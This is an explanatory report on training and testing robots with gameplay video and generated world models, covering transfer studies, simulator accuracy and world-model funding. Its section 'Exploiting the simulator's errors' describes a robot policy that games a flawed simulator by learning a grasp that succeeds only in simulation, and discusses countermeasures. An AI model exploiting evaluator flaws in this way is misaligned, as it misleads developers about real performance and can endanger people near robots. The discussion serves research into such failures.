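Other developers don't have Medal's labels, so most of them have had to work out what the players pressed. OpenAI did this in 2022 with Video PreTraining. Contractors played about 2,000 hours of *Minecraft* while software recorded their inputs. OpenAI used these recordings to train an inverse dynamics model, which then labelled about 70,000 hours of *Minecraft* video from the internet. OpenAI trained a policy on the labelled video, then improved it by trial and error. The policy could sometimes make a diamond pickaxe, but OpenAI tested it only in *Minecraft*.

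NitroGen, from NVIDIA and several universities, covers more than 1,000 games. Some players show a small picture of their controller in a corner of their videos, with the pressed buttons lit up. The researchers collected 71,000 hours of such videos from 818 creators and trained a program to read the controllers. It identified the buttons correctly 96% of the time and was somewhat less accurate with the sticks. The researchers then hid the controller in the training videos so that the model couldn't copy it.

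They also removed stretches in which the player did little, because the model had learned to do nothing too often. That left 40,000 hours. The filter makes sense for action games, but a robot near a person is often right to do nothing, and the filter removes the quiet moments that highlights also leave out.

To test transfer, the researchers left one game out of the training, then fine-tuned the model on it. They compared the result with an identical model trained only on the new game. With the same amount of data from that game, the pretrained model completed 10% more tasks on average, and up to 52% more for one type of task when it had just 30 hours of data. These are relative gains, so 52% could mean completing 38% of tasks instead of 25%.

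NitroGen's model takes its design from GR00T, NVIDIA's robot policy, but the researchers tested it only in games. The games paused while the model worked out its next actions, whereas a robot has to act while the people around it keep moving. The researchers left playing at normal speed for later.

Google DeepMind's SIMA 2, announced in November 2025, can follow instructions given in words because it is built on Gemini. It looks at the screen and uses a virtual keyboard and mouse. DeepMind reported that SIMA 2 roughly doubled the first SIMA's success rate, including in some games that were new to it. It is closer than General Intuition's demonstration to a machine that does what people ask, but DeepMind tested it only in virtual worlds.

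### A test that includes robots

*D2E* (Choi, Jung and colleagues, 2025), a project led by the Korean company MAUM.AI, is the best published test of transfer from games to robots. Fourteen people recorded 335 hours of play in 31 games within a month. The Droid recordings, a dataset of similar size, took 50 people at 13 institutions a year to collect.

Choi and colleagues used the recordings to train an inverse dynamics model, which then labelled another 1,055 hours of gameplay from YouTube. The model needed video from just after each action. Without it, the model's estimates of sideways mouse movement had a correlation of only 0.11 with the real movements, where 1 would be a perfect match. With an extra tenth of a second of video, the correlation rose to 0.80. This supports, at least in games, NVIDIA's suggestion that inferring an action from its result is easier than predicting it in advance.

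The labels were much less accurate in unfamiliar games. In *Battlefield 6*, the model got 48% of key presses right and misjudged the size of mouse movements by a factor of about three. After it saw a short sample of play with the correct inputs, it got the size almost right. Eight minutes of driving may similarly help it get a robot's speed right.

The researchers then trained a small image-and-text model with 1 billion parameters on the games and fine-tuned it for several robot tests. For the baseline, they skipped the game training. The table gives success rates.

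| Test | No games | 259 hours of recorded play | 1,300 hours, mostly YouTube |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated arm, LIBERO | 84.8% | 96.6% | 92.2% |
| LIBERO, long tasks only | 54.2% | 93.6% | 87.2% |
| Simulated arm, Meta-World | 19.9% | 25.0% | 24.8% |
| Simulated navigation, CANVAS | 75.3% | 75.3% | 83.3% |
| Real arm, pick and place | 70% | 80% | 80% |

The biggest improvement was in handling objects, which is surprising because playing games with a mouse and keyboard has little in common with gripping. Nearly all of that improvement came from LIBERO's long tasks, which require several steps in the right order. On the shorter tasks, the baseline already succeeded about 95% of the time. Games may therefore have taught the model more about following through a sequence of actions than about grasping things.

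The researchers fine-tuned each model on 208 demonstrations, then tested it on the real arm, which had to put a blue cube in a white box. The baseline succeeded in 21 of 30 attempts, and the two game-trained models succeeded in 24 each. A difference of three attempts could easily be luck, so the result is encouraging but weak evidence that training on games helps.

The navigation result is the most relevant to General Intuition. The human recordings alone made no difference to navigation, but adding the YouTube videos raised the success rate by eight percentage points. Much of the gain came when the instructions were misleading. In a simulated orchard, for example, success with such instructions rose from 53% to 87%. The YouTube videos worsened performance on manipulation in LIBERO. Choi and colleagues suggest that manipulation needs precise labels, while navigation benefits more from many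 varied examples.

This partly contradicts de Witte's argument that inferred actions aren't enough. They were good enough to improve navigation, the one skill General Intuition has shown on a robot. A competitor with a good inverse dynamics model and access to YouTube might therefore not need Medal. But the researchers didn't compare recorded and inferred labels for the same videos, so 1,055 hours of recorded labels might have worked better.

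### Touch, force and false physics

The case for training robots on games is strongest for movement through space. A player has to judge distances, find a way around obstacles and react in time, and a clip of the game records both the player's decisions and their results. In almost all games, nearby objects hide distant ones and solid objects block the way. Games differ in how they break the laws of physics. Cars fly in *Rocket League*, for example, and characters in other games survive long falls. A model trained on thousands of games should therefore best learn the rules they share, which also hold in a real office.

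The case is much weaker for handling objects. In many games, a player picks up a cup by pressing one button, and the game plays a ready-made animation. The action label is then "pick up", whether the cup is made of paper or full of hot coffee. The label doesn't include finger positions or grip force, because the player controlled neither. More clips can't supply this information. Converting controller inputs into robot movements also fails here, since two sticks can't directly control a hand with a dozen or more joints.

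Players also take less care to avoid mistakes, because mistakes in a game have little consequence. Someone hurrying down a corridor may slide along the wall, and a model that imitates players may learn to do the same. This could be one reason the robot clipped chair legs, though a forward-facing camera also loses sight of a chair before the robot's back legs have passed it.

De Witte presents simulated accidents as an advantage. In a statement reported by Takahashi, he said that on any given day the company sees more accidents in simulated driving than happen in the United States. Such recordings could help a model recognise when a crash is about to happen, which is hard to learn from ordinary driving because crashes are rare. But some players crash on purpose, and few drive as carefully as they would on a real road.

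He also said that leading robotics models and world models train on less than 1% of the action data that General Intuition can use. That may be true by volume, but an hour of *Fortnite* and an hour of folding shirts with a robot teach different things, and nobody has measured how many hours of one can replace an hour of the other. Vinod Khosla, whose firm has backed the company since its launch, conceded to Sources that it was unclear which data would prove most valuable.

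General Intuition doesn't seem to think games are enough either. It has launched Nerve, a jobs platform that pays gamers to label data, and they can move on to steering robots by remote control. According to i-SCOOP, the company also favours customers who can bring useful real-world data and different kinds of robot.

### Consent and licences

Medal's users can opt out of having their clips train these models. The setting is under "Medal AI", and Medal says opting out also removes a user's past data. Medal refers to opting both in and out, but it also tells users they can "turn this off", which suggests the setting is on by default. Many players may therefore be contributing to robotics research without choosing to.

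Removing a clip from a dataset doesn't remove what a model has already learned from it. Medal's statement doesn't cover models that finished training before the user opted out, or other players who appear in a clip and can't change the uploader's settings.

Sacra's profile calls Medal and General Intuition joint controllers of the data, a European privacy law term for organisations that decide together how to use personal information. Sacra's *Consent Shifts Threaten Data Moat* argues that the company's training data therefore depends on continuing consent, so stricter rules or more visible opt-outs could reduce how much it can use.

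Publishers also have a claim to gameplay clips, because the clips show their games. Medal assures users that they own their data, but that doesn't settle what a publisher may object to. MIRA's developers had Epic's permission. The dataset they released, Kyutai's *Rocket Science*, contains no human player data and is licensed only for non-commercial use. Anyone who wants to use the *Rocket League* footage commercially needs separate permission from Epic.

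Choi and colleagues chose YouTube videos with permissive licences, while NitroGen relied on publicly available videos. But a video's licence comes from its uploader, who usually doesn't own the rights to the game.

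## Can generated worlds replace real practice and testing?

Generated worlds can replace some of a robot's practice and many of its early tests, but not the final tests on hardware. Robots trained only in simulation have plugged in cables and sorted markers for an hour without help, and a video model has predicted fairly well which policies would do best on real arms. However, video models still get simple physics wrong, particularly where things touch, so a policy that practises in them may learn movements that fail in reality.

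### Written rules and learned rules

Engineers write the rules of a physics simulator by hand. For a falling cup, two of the rules are

new speed = old speed + 9.8 × Δ*t*

new height = old height − new speed × Δ*t*

where Δ*t* is a small step of time, such as a thousandth of a second, and 9.8 is the acceleration due to gravity in metres per second squared. Other rules cover friction and collisions, and one of them stops the cup from sinking into the table. If a simulated cup slides too far, an engineer can look up its friction value and change it.

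Most of the work is describing the scene, since somebody has to enter the shape, weight and friction of every object. Soft objects and people are also hard to simulate accurately, according to *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, a 2025 Google DeepMind report. Matching the picture to the robot's real camera images can take months.

A learned simulator, such as MIRA's version of *Rocket League*, is a world model that does the same job. The model infers how cups behave from its training videos, so nobody enters the cup's weight. But it has no friction value that an engineer can correct, and no rule that stops a finger from passing through the side of a cup.

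### Examples, practice and tests

Developers use both kinds of simulator to produce training examples. If a person has steered a robot arm to pick up a red cup, a video model can redraw the recording with a blue cup, another table and dimmer light, and developers can keep the original commands as labels. This turns one hour of demonstrations into many. It works for changes in appearance, but if the new cup is twice as wide, the original commands no longer fit and the robot learns a movement that misses the cup.

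A policy can also practise in a simulator, as the Dreamer agents did. Practice requires more accuracy than producing examples does because, according to the survey *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026), small errors can build up and break the robot's control.

Developers can also test finished policies in a simulator and try only the best on a real robot. Real tests are slow because it takes many attempts to measure a success rate precisely. NVIDIA calculates that a policy that succeeds in 90% of 70 attempts could plausibly have a true success rate from 80.5% to 95.9%. With 1,030 attempts, the range narrows to between 88.0% and 91.8%. At two minutes each, 1,030 attempts would take one robot more than 34 hours.

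A simulator can run attempts in parallel, and nobody has to put the objects back between them. But running more attempts only gives a more precise measure of how the policy performs in the simulator. If the simulated cup is easier to grip than a real one, more attempts won't reveal the error.

### The sim-to-real gap

A policy usually loses some performance when it moves from a simulator to a robot. Consider a gripper that holds a cup between two fingers. To keep the cup from slipping, each finger has to press with a force of at least

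*F* = *m* × *g* / (2 × *μ*)

where *m* is the cup's mass, *g* is 9.8 and *μ* measures the friction between finger and cup. A 300-gram cup with a *μ* of 0.6 needs about 2.5 newtons. If training rewards a gentle grip, the policy might settle on 2.6. But if the real cup has a *μ* of 0.4, it needs about 3.7 newtons, and the robot drops it.

The standard remedy is domain randomisation, which means changing the simulator's properties at random for every practice run. Training then looks for the policy π with the highest value of

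average over *ξ* of score(π, *ξ*)

where *ξ* is one random set of properties, such as friction, weight, lighting and camera position. If *μ* varies between 0.3 and 0.9, the policy has to press with 4.9 newtons to hold the most slippery cup, and it can then hold the real one too. In 2019, OpenAI used randomisation to train a robot hand that could manipulate a Rubik's Cube after practising only in simulation.

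The stronger grip of 4.9 newtons might crush a paper cup. It also fails outside the chosen range, since a wet glass of the same weight with a *μ* of 0.2 would need more than 7 newtons.

Learned simulators make some properties easier to randomise. A developer can use a prompt to change the weather or put a stranger in the room, but can't set the coefficient of friction to 0.4. Asking for a wet glass should change how the glass looks, but whether it also becomes more slippery depends on what the model learned from its training videos.

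### Genie, GWM-1, Cosmos and Marble

Google DeepMind's Genie generates a world frame by frame as someone moves through it, so it is mainly a place to practise. Engadget's *Google DeepMind's Genie 3 can dynamically alter the state* reported that Genie 2 could run for at most a minute and often went wrong much sooner. *Genie 3* (Parker-Holder and Fruchter, 2025) reported that Genie 3 ran for a few minutes but retained what a place looked like for only about one minute.

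Genie 4, announced in late October 2026, keeps a scene consistent for up to two minutes, according to *Google's Genie 4 lets you build worlds that sound and move* (Gangwar, 2026). That is long enough for a robot to pick up a cup, but if it puts the cup in a cupboard and comes back three minutes later, it may find a different cup there.

For robot arms, control is a bigger obstacle than memory. DeepMind's game-playing agent, SIMA, pursued goals in Genie 3's worlds by sending navigation commands, and Parker-Holder and Fruchter list the narrow range of actions available to agents as a limitation. Genie 4 adds sound and more realistic collisions, and users can change the scene with prompts while it runs. It went first to selected testers, and Gangwar notes that longer sessions can still produce visual inconsistencies. Genie therefore looks more useful for teaching robots to move around a room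 than to handle objects.

Runway's GWM-1, from December 2025, has a robotics version that predicts video from a robot's commands. Runway offers it to produce training data and test policies. The company built GWM-1 on its video generator Gen-4.5 and has acknowledged that generator's faults. Objects may vanish, effects sometimes come before their causes, and actions succeed too often, so that a badly aimed kick still scores a goal. The last fault is a particular problem for testing policies, because it could hide a robot's failures.

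NVIDIA's Cosmos 3, from June 2026, is meant for all three uses. Its technical report, *Cosmos 3* (2026), describes a single model that handles language, images, video, sound and actions. Axios' *Nvidia expands AI push with Cosmos 3 world model* (2026) reports that NVIDIA trained it on 20 trillion tokens, including 400 million real and synthetic videos, as well as action data from people and robots. The synthetic videos bring it somewhat closer to the Journal's description than the earlier Cosmos, which learned from real footage.

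NVIDIA has released two versions, Nano and Super, along with training scripts and datasets, so developers can fine-tune the model for their own robots. NVIDIA reports that developers already use open world models to generate training data and test policies, though it has a commercial interest in that use.

World Labs' Marble supplies environments for other simulators because its stored 3D scenes have no physics. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in February that Marble could make a replica of a robot's surroundings and export it to other companies' simulation software.

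World Labs has since bought a company that works on the missing physics. On July 21, 2026, World Labs (2026) announced its acquisition of SceniX, a robotics company, without giving a price. A week later, World Labs' *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (2026) described SceniX's system, which works as follows:

1. The team records the robot, its cameras, the surroundings, the objects and some demonstrations of the task.
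2. The system reconstructs all this as an interactive simulation, using different techniques for different objects.
3. The team runs the same commands in the simulation and on the real robot, and compares what happens.
4. The system varies the lighting, clutter, physics and camera position, and a policy practises in the resulting worlds.

Policies trained this way, with no real-world training data, controlled real robots. One handled a power cord, another plugged and unplugged cables, and others moved test tubes or picked single pencils out of a pile. Each worked for an hour without human help. This is good evidence that simulated practice can replace real practice for some jobs, including ones with flexible cables, which are hard to simulate.

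World Labs reports that the policies ran without failure, but it doesn't say how many attempts were made or what would have counted as a failure. The simulations needed real data, including demonstrations of the task, even though the policies did not. The saving therefore depends on how much recording each new job requires, which the company hasn't published.

### Predicting real success

DeepMind's Veo study tested whether a generated world can rank policies. The researchers fine-tuned Veo 2, Google's video generator, on robot recordings until it could predict the views from four cameras, given the robot's planned positions. In each test, a policy received the generated images and chose its next movements, and Veo then generated what the cameras would see. After eight seconds of video, a person judged whether the robot had succeeded.

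The team compared these judgements with more than 1,600 real trials on a two-armed robot. In familiar scenes, Veo ranked eight versions of the Gemini Robotics policy accurately, but its predicted success rates were lower than the real ones.

The researchers then used an image editor to add things the policies had not seen in training. Veo predicted that the best policy would be hurt least by stray toys on the table, more by a new background, and most by an unfamiliar object to pick up. Real trials confirmed this order. The correlation between predicted and real success was 0.86, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship, and the ranking error was 0.06.

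An invented example with three policies shows what such figures mean.

| Policy | Real success | Predicted success |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 50% |
| B | 60% | 30% |
| C | 50% | 35% |

All the predictions are too low, but that alone doesn't affect the ranking. The simulator correctly ranks A first but swaps B and C. The ranking error is the average, across policies, of the largest real difference between each policy and any policy it is wrongly ranked against. That difference is 0 for A and 0.1 each for B and C, so the ranking error is 0.07. The correlation is 0.84. A team can use a simulator this accurate to help discard bad policies, but not to choose reliably between similar ones. DeepMind's own figures are rough because they compare only a few kinds of scene.

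The videos also showed why a policy failed. When told to put a pink brush in a bowl, the robot reached for a more familiar banana. In another generated scene, it closed a laptop as instructed, even though a pair of scissors lay on it. In a third, it touched a person's hand while grabbing a block. The team reproduced the unsafe behaviour with real props. Safety tests like these are probably the best argument for generated worlds, because they can reveal such failures without putting anyone at risk. But they can't show that a robot is safe, since the video model may miss other dangers.

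Veo still had trouble with contact, especially with small objects. In one video, a new object appeared while the gripper was handling another. The eight-second limit is also too short for most household jobs.

A later simulator ran longer and predicted better. *ProWorld* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.95 across 12 combinations of policy and task, compared with 0.67 for Cosmos 3 Nano and 0.33 for an older model, Ctrl-World. The simulator can sustain simulations for more than half a minute.

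World Labs argues that a simulation doesn't have to match real success rates exactly, as long as it leads developers to the same decisions. It ran 2,000 simulated and 100 real trials for each version of a policy that passes a cube from one robot arm to the other, and found that the simulated rankings matched the real ones. Half the real trials put the cube in positions that the policy's training had covered. With 45 successes in those 50 trials, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 78% to 97%, so the real results are an imprecise standard for judging the simulation.

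### Better pictures, better robots?

Better-looking video doesn't reliably make a robot more successful. In *World-in-World*, by Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), an agent proposed several plans, a video model generated the outcome of each, and the agent carried out the plan whose predicted outcome seemed best. All the tests took place in physics simulators, not on real robots. The table gives the best result for each task in the main comparison.

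| Task | Without a world model | With a world model |
|---|---|---|
| Recognise a partly hidden object | 50.3% | 64.8% |
| Find the place shown in a photograph | 35.4% | 46.5% |
| Handle objects, plans from an image-and-text model | 44.5% | 46.5% |
| Handle objects, plans from a specialised robot policy | 24.0% | 44.7% |

With a world model, the image-and-text model succeeded at handling objects four more times in 200 attempts, which could easily be chance. The specialised policy improved far more, but only to the level the image-and-text model reached without a world model. Zhang and colleagues think the video models were better at predicting how a view changes as the agent moves than what happens when a gripper touches something.

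They also found that a model's ability to follow the agent's commands mattered more than the quality of its pictures. After fine-tuning on recordings of actions and their results, a model with 1.5 billion parameters helped the agent recognise 61.0% of the hidden objects. Wan 2.1, with 14 billion parameters and no such fine-tuning, reached 58.3%. But Runway's Gen-4 produced the best recognition result, 64.8%, with only text prompts to control it, so a strong enough video model can sometimes make up for coarse control.

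*WorldArena* (2026) supports the same conclusion. Google's Veo 3.1 and Alibaba's Wan 2.6 produced the best-looking videos in its tests, but showed only limited improvement on measures that matter for robots.

One reason is that a video can look right and still break the laws of physics. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models' Last Exam in Physics*, gave eight video models the opening picture of an experiment and a description of how it should continue. Software then measured the motion in the 1,280 resulting videos. In the free-fall test, for example, an object should fall four times as far in twice the time, so a cup that has dropped 20 cm after 0.2 seconds should have dropped about 80 cm after 0.4. Because the test uses a ratio, it works whatever the scale of the picture.

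The scores run from 0 to 100, and a video can earn up to 15 points just for keeping its objects visible and consistent.

| Test | Best of the eight models | Cosmos 3 Super |
|---|---|---|
| Free fall | 34.5 | 34.5 |
| Collision between equal masses | 26.1 | 14.5 |
| Object toppling over an edge | 66.5 | 34.0 |
| Ball rolling without slipping | 75.6 | 28.8 |
| Water levels in connected containers | 99.0 | 97.7 |
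| All 40 tests | 57.8 | 42.5 |

Cosmos had the third-highest overall score. It did very well with still water, but at least 12 of its 14.5 points for collisions came from consistency, so it earned almost nothing for their physics. In the free-fall test, all the models' videos passed the consistency check, but the average score was only 26.6. A viewer would see a cup that kept its shape but fell at the wrong speed.

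The measuring software seems sound, because simple animations with correct physics scored 97.5 on average. But the test includes no robots, and some of its experiments, such as those with magnets, matter little in a kitchen. The scores may therefore understate how well a model fine-tuned on robot recordings would handle grasping. Making models larger is still unlikely to solve the problem by itself. *Robotic Video World Models* (2026), a survey, found that larger models tend to produce better-looking and more consistent video but still fail to follow physical laws.

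*WorldPhy* (2026), a benchmark for robotics, points out that a generated video can closely resemble a real one and still show an impossible grasp, because the fingertips fill only a small part of the picture. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) describes a stricter check, RoboWM-Bench, which extracts the actions from a generated video and tests whether a robot can physically carry them out.

### Exploiting the simulator's errors

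A policy that practises in a flawed simulator may come to depend on the flaws. For example, a robot whose gripper opens to at most 8 cm might have to pick up a mug 9 cm wide. The fingers can't fit around the mug, but they can pinch its handle, which works 70% of the time. The simulator was trained on videos containing thousands of successful grasps and few failures, so when the fingers come down over the body of the mug, it generates a successful grasp. The fingers pass through the sides, close, and lift the mug.

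| Grasp | Success in the simulator | Success in reality |
|---|---|---|
| Handle | 70% | 70% |
| Body | 95% | 0% |

Training favours the higher score, so the policy switches from the handle to the body. Its success rate rises from 70% to 95% in simulation but falls from 70% to zero in reality. More simulated practice reinforces the switch.

This can happen even when errors are rare. In effect, training looks for the action with the largest value of

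real success + the simulator's error

If the simulator scores ten out of 1,000 possible grasps far too highly, a developer who checks a few at random will probably miss all ten. A policy that searches for high scores has a good chance of finding one. Policies also exploit bugs in physics simulators, but those simulators store the shapes of objects, so an engineer can add a check that ends the run when two shapes overlap. That check won't work on a video model that predicts only pixels, because it stores no shapes.

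One protection is to train the simulator on failures as well as successes. Without failure data, the line fitted to ProWorld's results implied a predicted success rate of about 18% for a policy that always fails in reality. Adding failures reduced this to about 11%. The failures helped even though they came from other kinds of robot, which is useful because few teams record many of their own robot's mistakes.

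Developers can also train several simulators and distrust any result on which they disagree:

cautious score = average prediction − *k* × spread of the predictions

Here *k* sets how cautious to be. Suppose five simulators give the body grasp success rates of 95%, 20%, 10%, 90% and 15%. The average is 46% and the spread, measured as a standard deviation, is about 38 points. With *k* set to 1, the cautious score is 8%. If all five give the handle grasp a success rate within two points of 70%, its score is almost 69%, and the policy chooses the handle. But if all five were trained on the same successful grasps, they may all make the same mistake.

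Dreamer 4's penalty for straying from human behaviour would also help here, since people don't try to push a gripper through a mug. But it would make the policy less likely to find a good grasp that no person had demonstrated.

A few attempts on a real robot would expose the mistake with the mug. The developers could add recordings of those attempts to the simulator's training data and let the policy practise again. World Labs describes such a loop, in which real results improve both the simulated world and the policy.

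## Who is investing, how much, and in what?

Venture capital firms, wealthy individuals and large technology companies have invested about $3.3 billion in five leading world-model start-ups since October 2025. Three companies that build other software for robots raised another $2.4 billion over roughly the same period, and investors tend to value them more highly than the world-model start-ups. Both sums are far below the $47.4 billion that "physical AI" start-ups reportedly raised in the first half of 2026, nearly half of which went to a robotaxi operator and a weapons maker. The little that is known about revenue suggests it is tiny compared with the prices investors are paying.

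### General Intuition's three rounds

General Intuition launched in October 2025 with $133.7 million in funding. According to SiliconANGLE's *Spatial-temporal reasoning startup General Intuition closes $133.7M investment* (2025), Khosla Ventures and General Catalyst led the round, and Raine Ventures also invested. Sources reported that most of the money came from Vinod Khosla, the founder of Khosla Ventures and one of the first investors in OpenAI.

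On June 25, 2026, the company announced that it had raised $320 million in a second round at a valuation of $2.3 billion. Khosla Ventures led again. GamesBeat lists General Catalyst, Hedosophia, Jeff Bezos, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and former racing driver Nico Rosberg among the other investors. InvestGame (2026) specifies that the $2.3 billion is a post-money valuation, which includes the new investment, so the company was valued at $1.98 billion before the round.

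The company probably closed this round in January and announced it in June. Mobilegamer.biz, citing a LinkedIn post by de Witte, dates the round to January. GamesBeat, which interviewed de Witte, and InvestGame both say that the deal closed that month and that the company kept it quiet until June. However, on June 18, SiliconANGLE's *Game-clip AI startup General Intuition in talks to raise $300M* (2026) relayed a TechCrunch story that the company was still negotiating, at a valuation of just over $2 billion. TechCrunch's sources may have been describing a deal that was already done.

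The next round became public just as Mims's article appeared. On August 24, Axios (2026), also citing TechCrunch, reported talks with Valor Equity Partners, Point72 Ventures and Seven Seven Six at a pre-money valuation of $6 billion. Two days later, IO+'s *AI company General Intuition is on track to reach $6 billion* (2026) put the investment at about $200 million. It credited the details to TechCrunch and the Wall Street Journal, which may refer to Mims's article or to a separate Journal report.

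General Intuition announced on September 29 that it had raised $220 million at a $6.2 billion valuation. Valor led the round, and Atreides, Seven Seven Six, Point72, Khosla Ventures and General Catalyst joined it. Adding $220 million to the $6 billion in the August reports gives $6.22 billion, so the announced valuation is almost certainly post-money.

The three rounds total $673.7 million, consistent with the "more than $650 million" that Takahashi reported. The valuation rose by a factor of 2.7 in about three months if measured by announcement dates, or about eight months if measured by closing dates, which is fairer. Some of the increase is the new cash itself. Excluding that cash, the valuation rose by a factor of 2.6, from $2.3 billion after the January round to $6 billion before the September one.

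General Intuition's $6.2 billion valuation is based on the price investors paid for about 3.5% of the company in September, applied to all its shares. This method often overstates a company's total value, because new investors usually get rights that ordinary shareholders lack, such as being repaid first if the company is sold for a low price. Earlier investors bought about 14% of the company for $320 million in January. At the September price, their shares were worth roughly $835 million, as long as the company issued no other shares in between.

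Much of the money is spent on computing. De Witte told GamesBeat, half joking, that "GPUs are expensive," and InvestGame reports that the January funding will pay for more computing power from CoreWeave. The company had 25 employees in June, so the second round alone came to almost $13 million per employee. It plans to use the September funding to hire in New York and Europe.

### Who else has raised money

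InvestGame groups General Intuition with two other world-model companies that each raised at least $300 million within a few months of General Intuition's round. Decart focuses on running world models efficiently on different kinds of hardware, while Odyssey builds general simulations of the world, partly for robotics. The two largest world-model rounds went to companies led by well-known researchers, LeCun's AMI Labs and Fei-Fei Li's World Labs. The World Labs figure comes from Synaptic's market analysts.

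Among the companies that mainly build robot policies, Generalist AI has the best-documented funding round. Radical Ventures led the $400 million round, which valued the company at $2 billion, and existing investors NVentures (NVIDIA's venture arm) and Bezos Expeditions joined (SiliconANGLE, *Generalist AI raises $400M at $2B valuation to build general intelligence*, 2026). Sacra puts Generalist's earlier funding at about $140 million. The figures for Skild AI are less reliable because they come from *Growth Stage Startup Pulse*, an automated digest.

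In October, Stanciuc (2026) reported that FieldAI, whose software runs other manufacturers' robots, was set to raise $700 million (*Robot software startup FieldAI is set to raise $700M*). At the end of the month, Dina (2026) cited a Bloomberg report that Physical Intelligence, the company behind π0.5, was seeking at least $1 billion (*Physical Intelligence in talks at $20bn with no revenue yet*). The company had raised $600 million in 2025, according to PitchBook's *Q4 2025 Robotics & Physical AI VC Trends*.

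Some of the largest investments went to companies that build the robots themselves. Bloomberg's *Humanoid Firm Apptronik Triples Valuation to Over $5.5 Billion* (2026) names Google, Mercedes-Benz and B Capital as lead investors in Apptronik. TechInsights' *NEURA Robotics Raises $1.4B to Advance Physical AI Platform* (2026) lists NVIDIA, Amazon, Qualcomm and Bosch among Neura's backers.

In the table, "both" means the company builds world models and robot policies, and a dash means the source gives no valuation.

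| Company | Date | Amount | Valuation | Builds | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical Intelligence | 2025 | $600M | – | Both | PitchBook |
| Skild AI | 2026 | $1.4B | Over $14B | Robot policies | *Growth Stage Startup Pulse* |
| World Labs | 2026 | $1B | – | World models | Synaptic |
| Apptronik | February 2026 | $520M | Over $5.5B | Humanoid robots | Bloomberg |
| AMI Labs | March 2026 | $1.03B | – | World models | Bloomberg Government |
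| Decart | By June 2026 | $300M | About $4B | World models | InvestGame |
| Odyssey | By June 2026 | $310M | $1.45B | World models | InvestGame |
| Generalist AI | June 2026 | $400M | $2B | Robot policies | SiliconANGLE |
| Neura Robotics | June 2026 | Up to $1.4B | – | Robots and their software | TechInsights |
| FieldAI | October 2026 (planned) | $700M | $10B | Robot policies | Stanciuc |
| Physical Intelligence | October 2026 (in talks) | At least $1B | About $20B | Both | Dina |

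These rounds support Mims's claim that investors are rushing in, but they don't show a particular preference for world models. The three companies with the highest valuations in the table, Physical Intelligence, Skild and FieldAI, all have a policy as their main product. Physical Intelligence counts as "both" only because π0.7 uses a world model to generate an image of its next intermediate goal. General Intuition also mainly sells action models. Investors seem to be paying for software that controls robots, however developers train it.

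Robotics companies in China raised CNY93.5 billion ($13.8 billion) in 322 deals in the first half of 2026, five times as much as a year earlier, according to Yicai's *China's Embodied AI Financing Jumps Five Times to Nearly USD14 Billion* (2026). The data come from ITJuzi, a Chinese investment database. The average deal was about $43 million, much smaller than any in the table. Yicai attributes the jump to progress in language models, government support and the hope that leading companies will soon go public. DeepSeek and Moonshot, two Chinese laboratories known for their language models, are also moving into robotics, according to a Financial Times report that AIAIAI.FYI's *Robotics & physical AI* summarised in early December.

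### What large companies are spending

The published amounts are for whole funding rounds, so they don't show how much NVIDIA put into Generalist or Google into Apptronik. Venture totals also leave out what the two companies spend on their own research, such as NVIDIA's Cosmos and Google's Genie. Developing world models therefore costs more than the start-ups' funding suggests, possibly much more.

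NVIDIA has another reason to invest. It is the main supplier of the graphics processors that robotics start-ups need in large numbers, so some of the money investors put into these companies comes back to NVIDIA as sales. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has described physical AI as a $50 trillion opportunity, which is more than a third of what the world produces in a year. A figure that large can only refer to all the industries that robots might change, not to spending on robot software.

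### Where the $47.4 billion comes from

AsiaAI.FYI's *Physical AI's $47.4B Surge* (August 23, 2026) reports that venture investment in "physical AI" start-ups reached $47.4 billion in the first half of the year. It summarises an August 21 article on the Taiwanese site TechOrange and attributes the data to Crunchbase, a company that keeps a database of start-up investments.

The category covers robotics, autonomous vehicles, aerospace and industrial automation. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, raised $16 billion of the total. Anduril, which makes drones and other weapons, raised $5 billion. Waymo arguably counts, because a self-driving car is a kind of robot and some developers of driving software use world models, but much of its money pays for running and expanding a taxi fleet.

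A second estimate, from ION Analytics, has the same problem. Using Mergermarket data, ION counted $24.2 billion for North America in the first quarter alone, including takeovers, but Waymo accounted for about two thirds of that.

| What is counted | Crunchbase, worldwide, January to June 2026 | Mergermarket, North America, January to March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | $47.4B | $24.2B |
| Without Waymo | $31.4B | $8.2B |
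| Without Waymo and Anduril | $26.4B | – |

The latest rounds of AMI Labs, World Labs, Decart and Odyssey, plus General Intuition's second round, total about $3 billion, or 6% of the $47.4 billion. World models' true share is higher because other companies also build them, but most of the total clearly went to something else.

The growth figures need similar care. AsiaAI.FYI reports an 80% increase over the first half of 2025, which implies that start-ups raised about $26.3 billion then. Its chart leaves that period out and shows $12 billion for the second half of 2025, which makes investment appear to have quadrupled. Without Waymo and Anduril, the total for the first half of 2026 is almost the same as the full total a year earlier. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the 2025 figure probably includes some very large deals too, but it shows how much two companies can affect the trend.

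Later data give better evidence that the increase was broad and not the result of one or two giant deals. Institutional Investor's *Hedge Funds Embrace Robotics* reported in November that robotics start-ups had raised $9.9 billion in the third quarter, up from $4.3 billion a year earlier, according to Crunchbase. About 75 robotics companies that have raised money in the past three years are worth at least $1 billion, and 45 of them passed that mark in 2026.

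Estimates for the whole of 2025 differ even more, with the highest almost three times the lowest. PitchBook counted $27.6 billion in 1,009 deals. Andra Keay, who publishes monthly lists of robotics investments, estimated about $35 billion in the newsletter *Robots & Startups*. Synaptic's estimate is $40.7 billion. The newsletter superfreshai, a weaker source that uses data from the research firm CB Insights, gives $78 billion for physical AI.

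PitchBook's breakdown is the most useful for judging Mims's claim. Its total includes components and robots for medicine, farming, warehouses and defence. Only $3.4 billion, about 12%, went to companies in its "software and AI" category, which probably includes most developers of world models and robot policies.

Even the broadest estimate is small compared with the money going into chatbots. Start-ups of all kinds raised $510 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Crunchbase figures in SiliconANGLE (2026). Physical AI received about 9% of that, even counting Waymo and Anduril. OpenAI and Anthropic together received $217 billion, more than four times as much as all physical AI companies combined.

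### The investors' reasoning

Most of the published arguments for these investments come from people who would profit if they were right. Vinod Khosla, whose firm led General Intuition's first two funding rounds, predicts that large action models will produce "several of the most valuable companies in AI". In *The Robot Report*, the investor Janis Skriveris argued that general-purpose models would do for hardware what language models did for business software, a comparison close to the one in the Journal's subheading.

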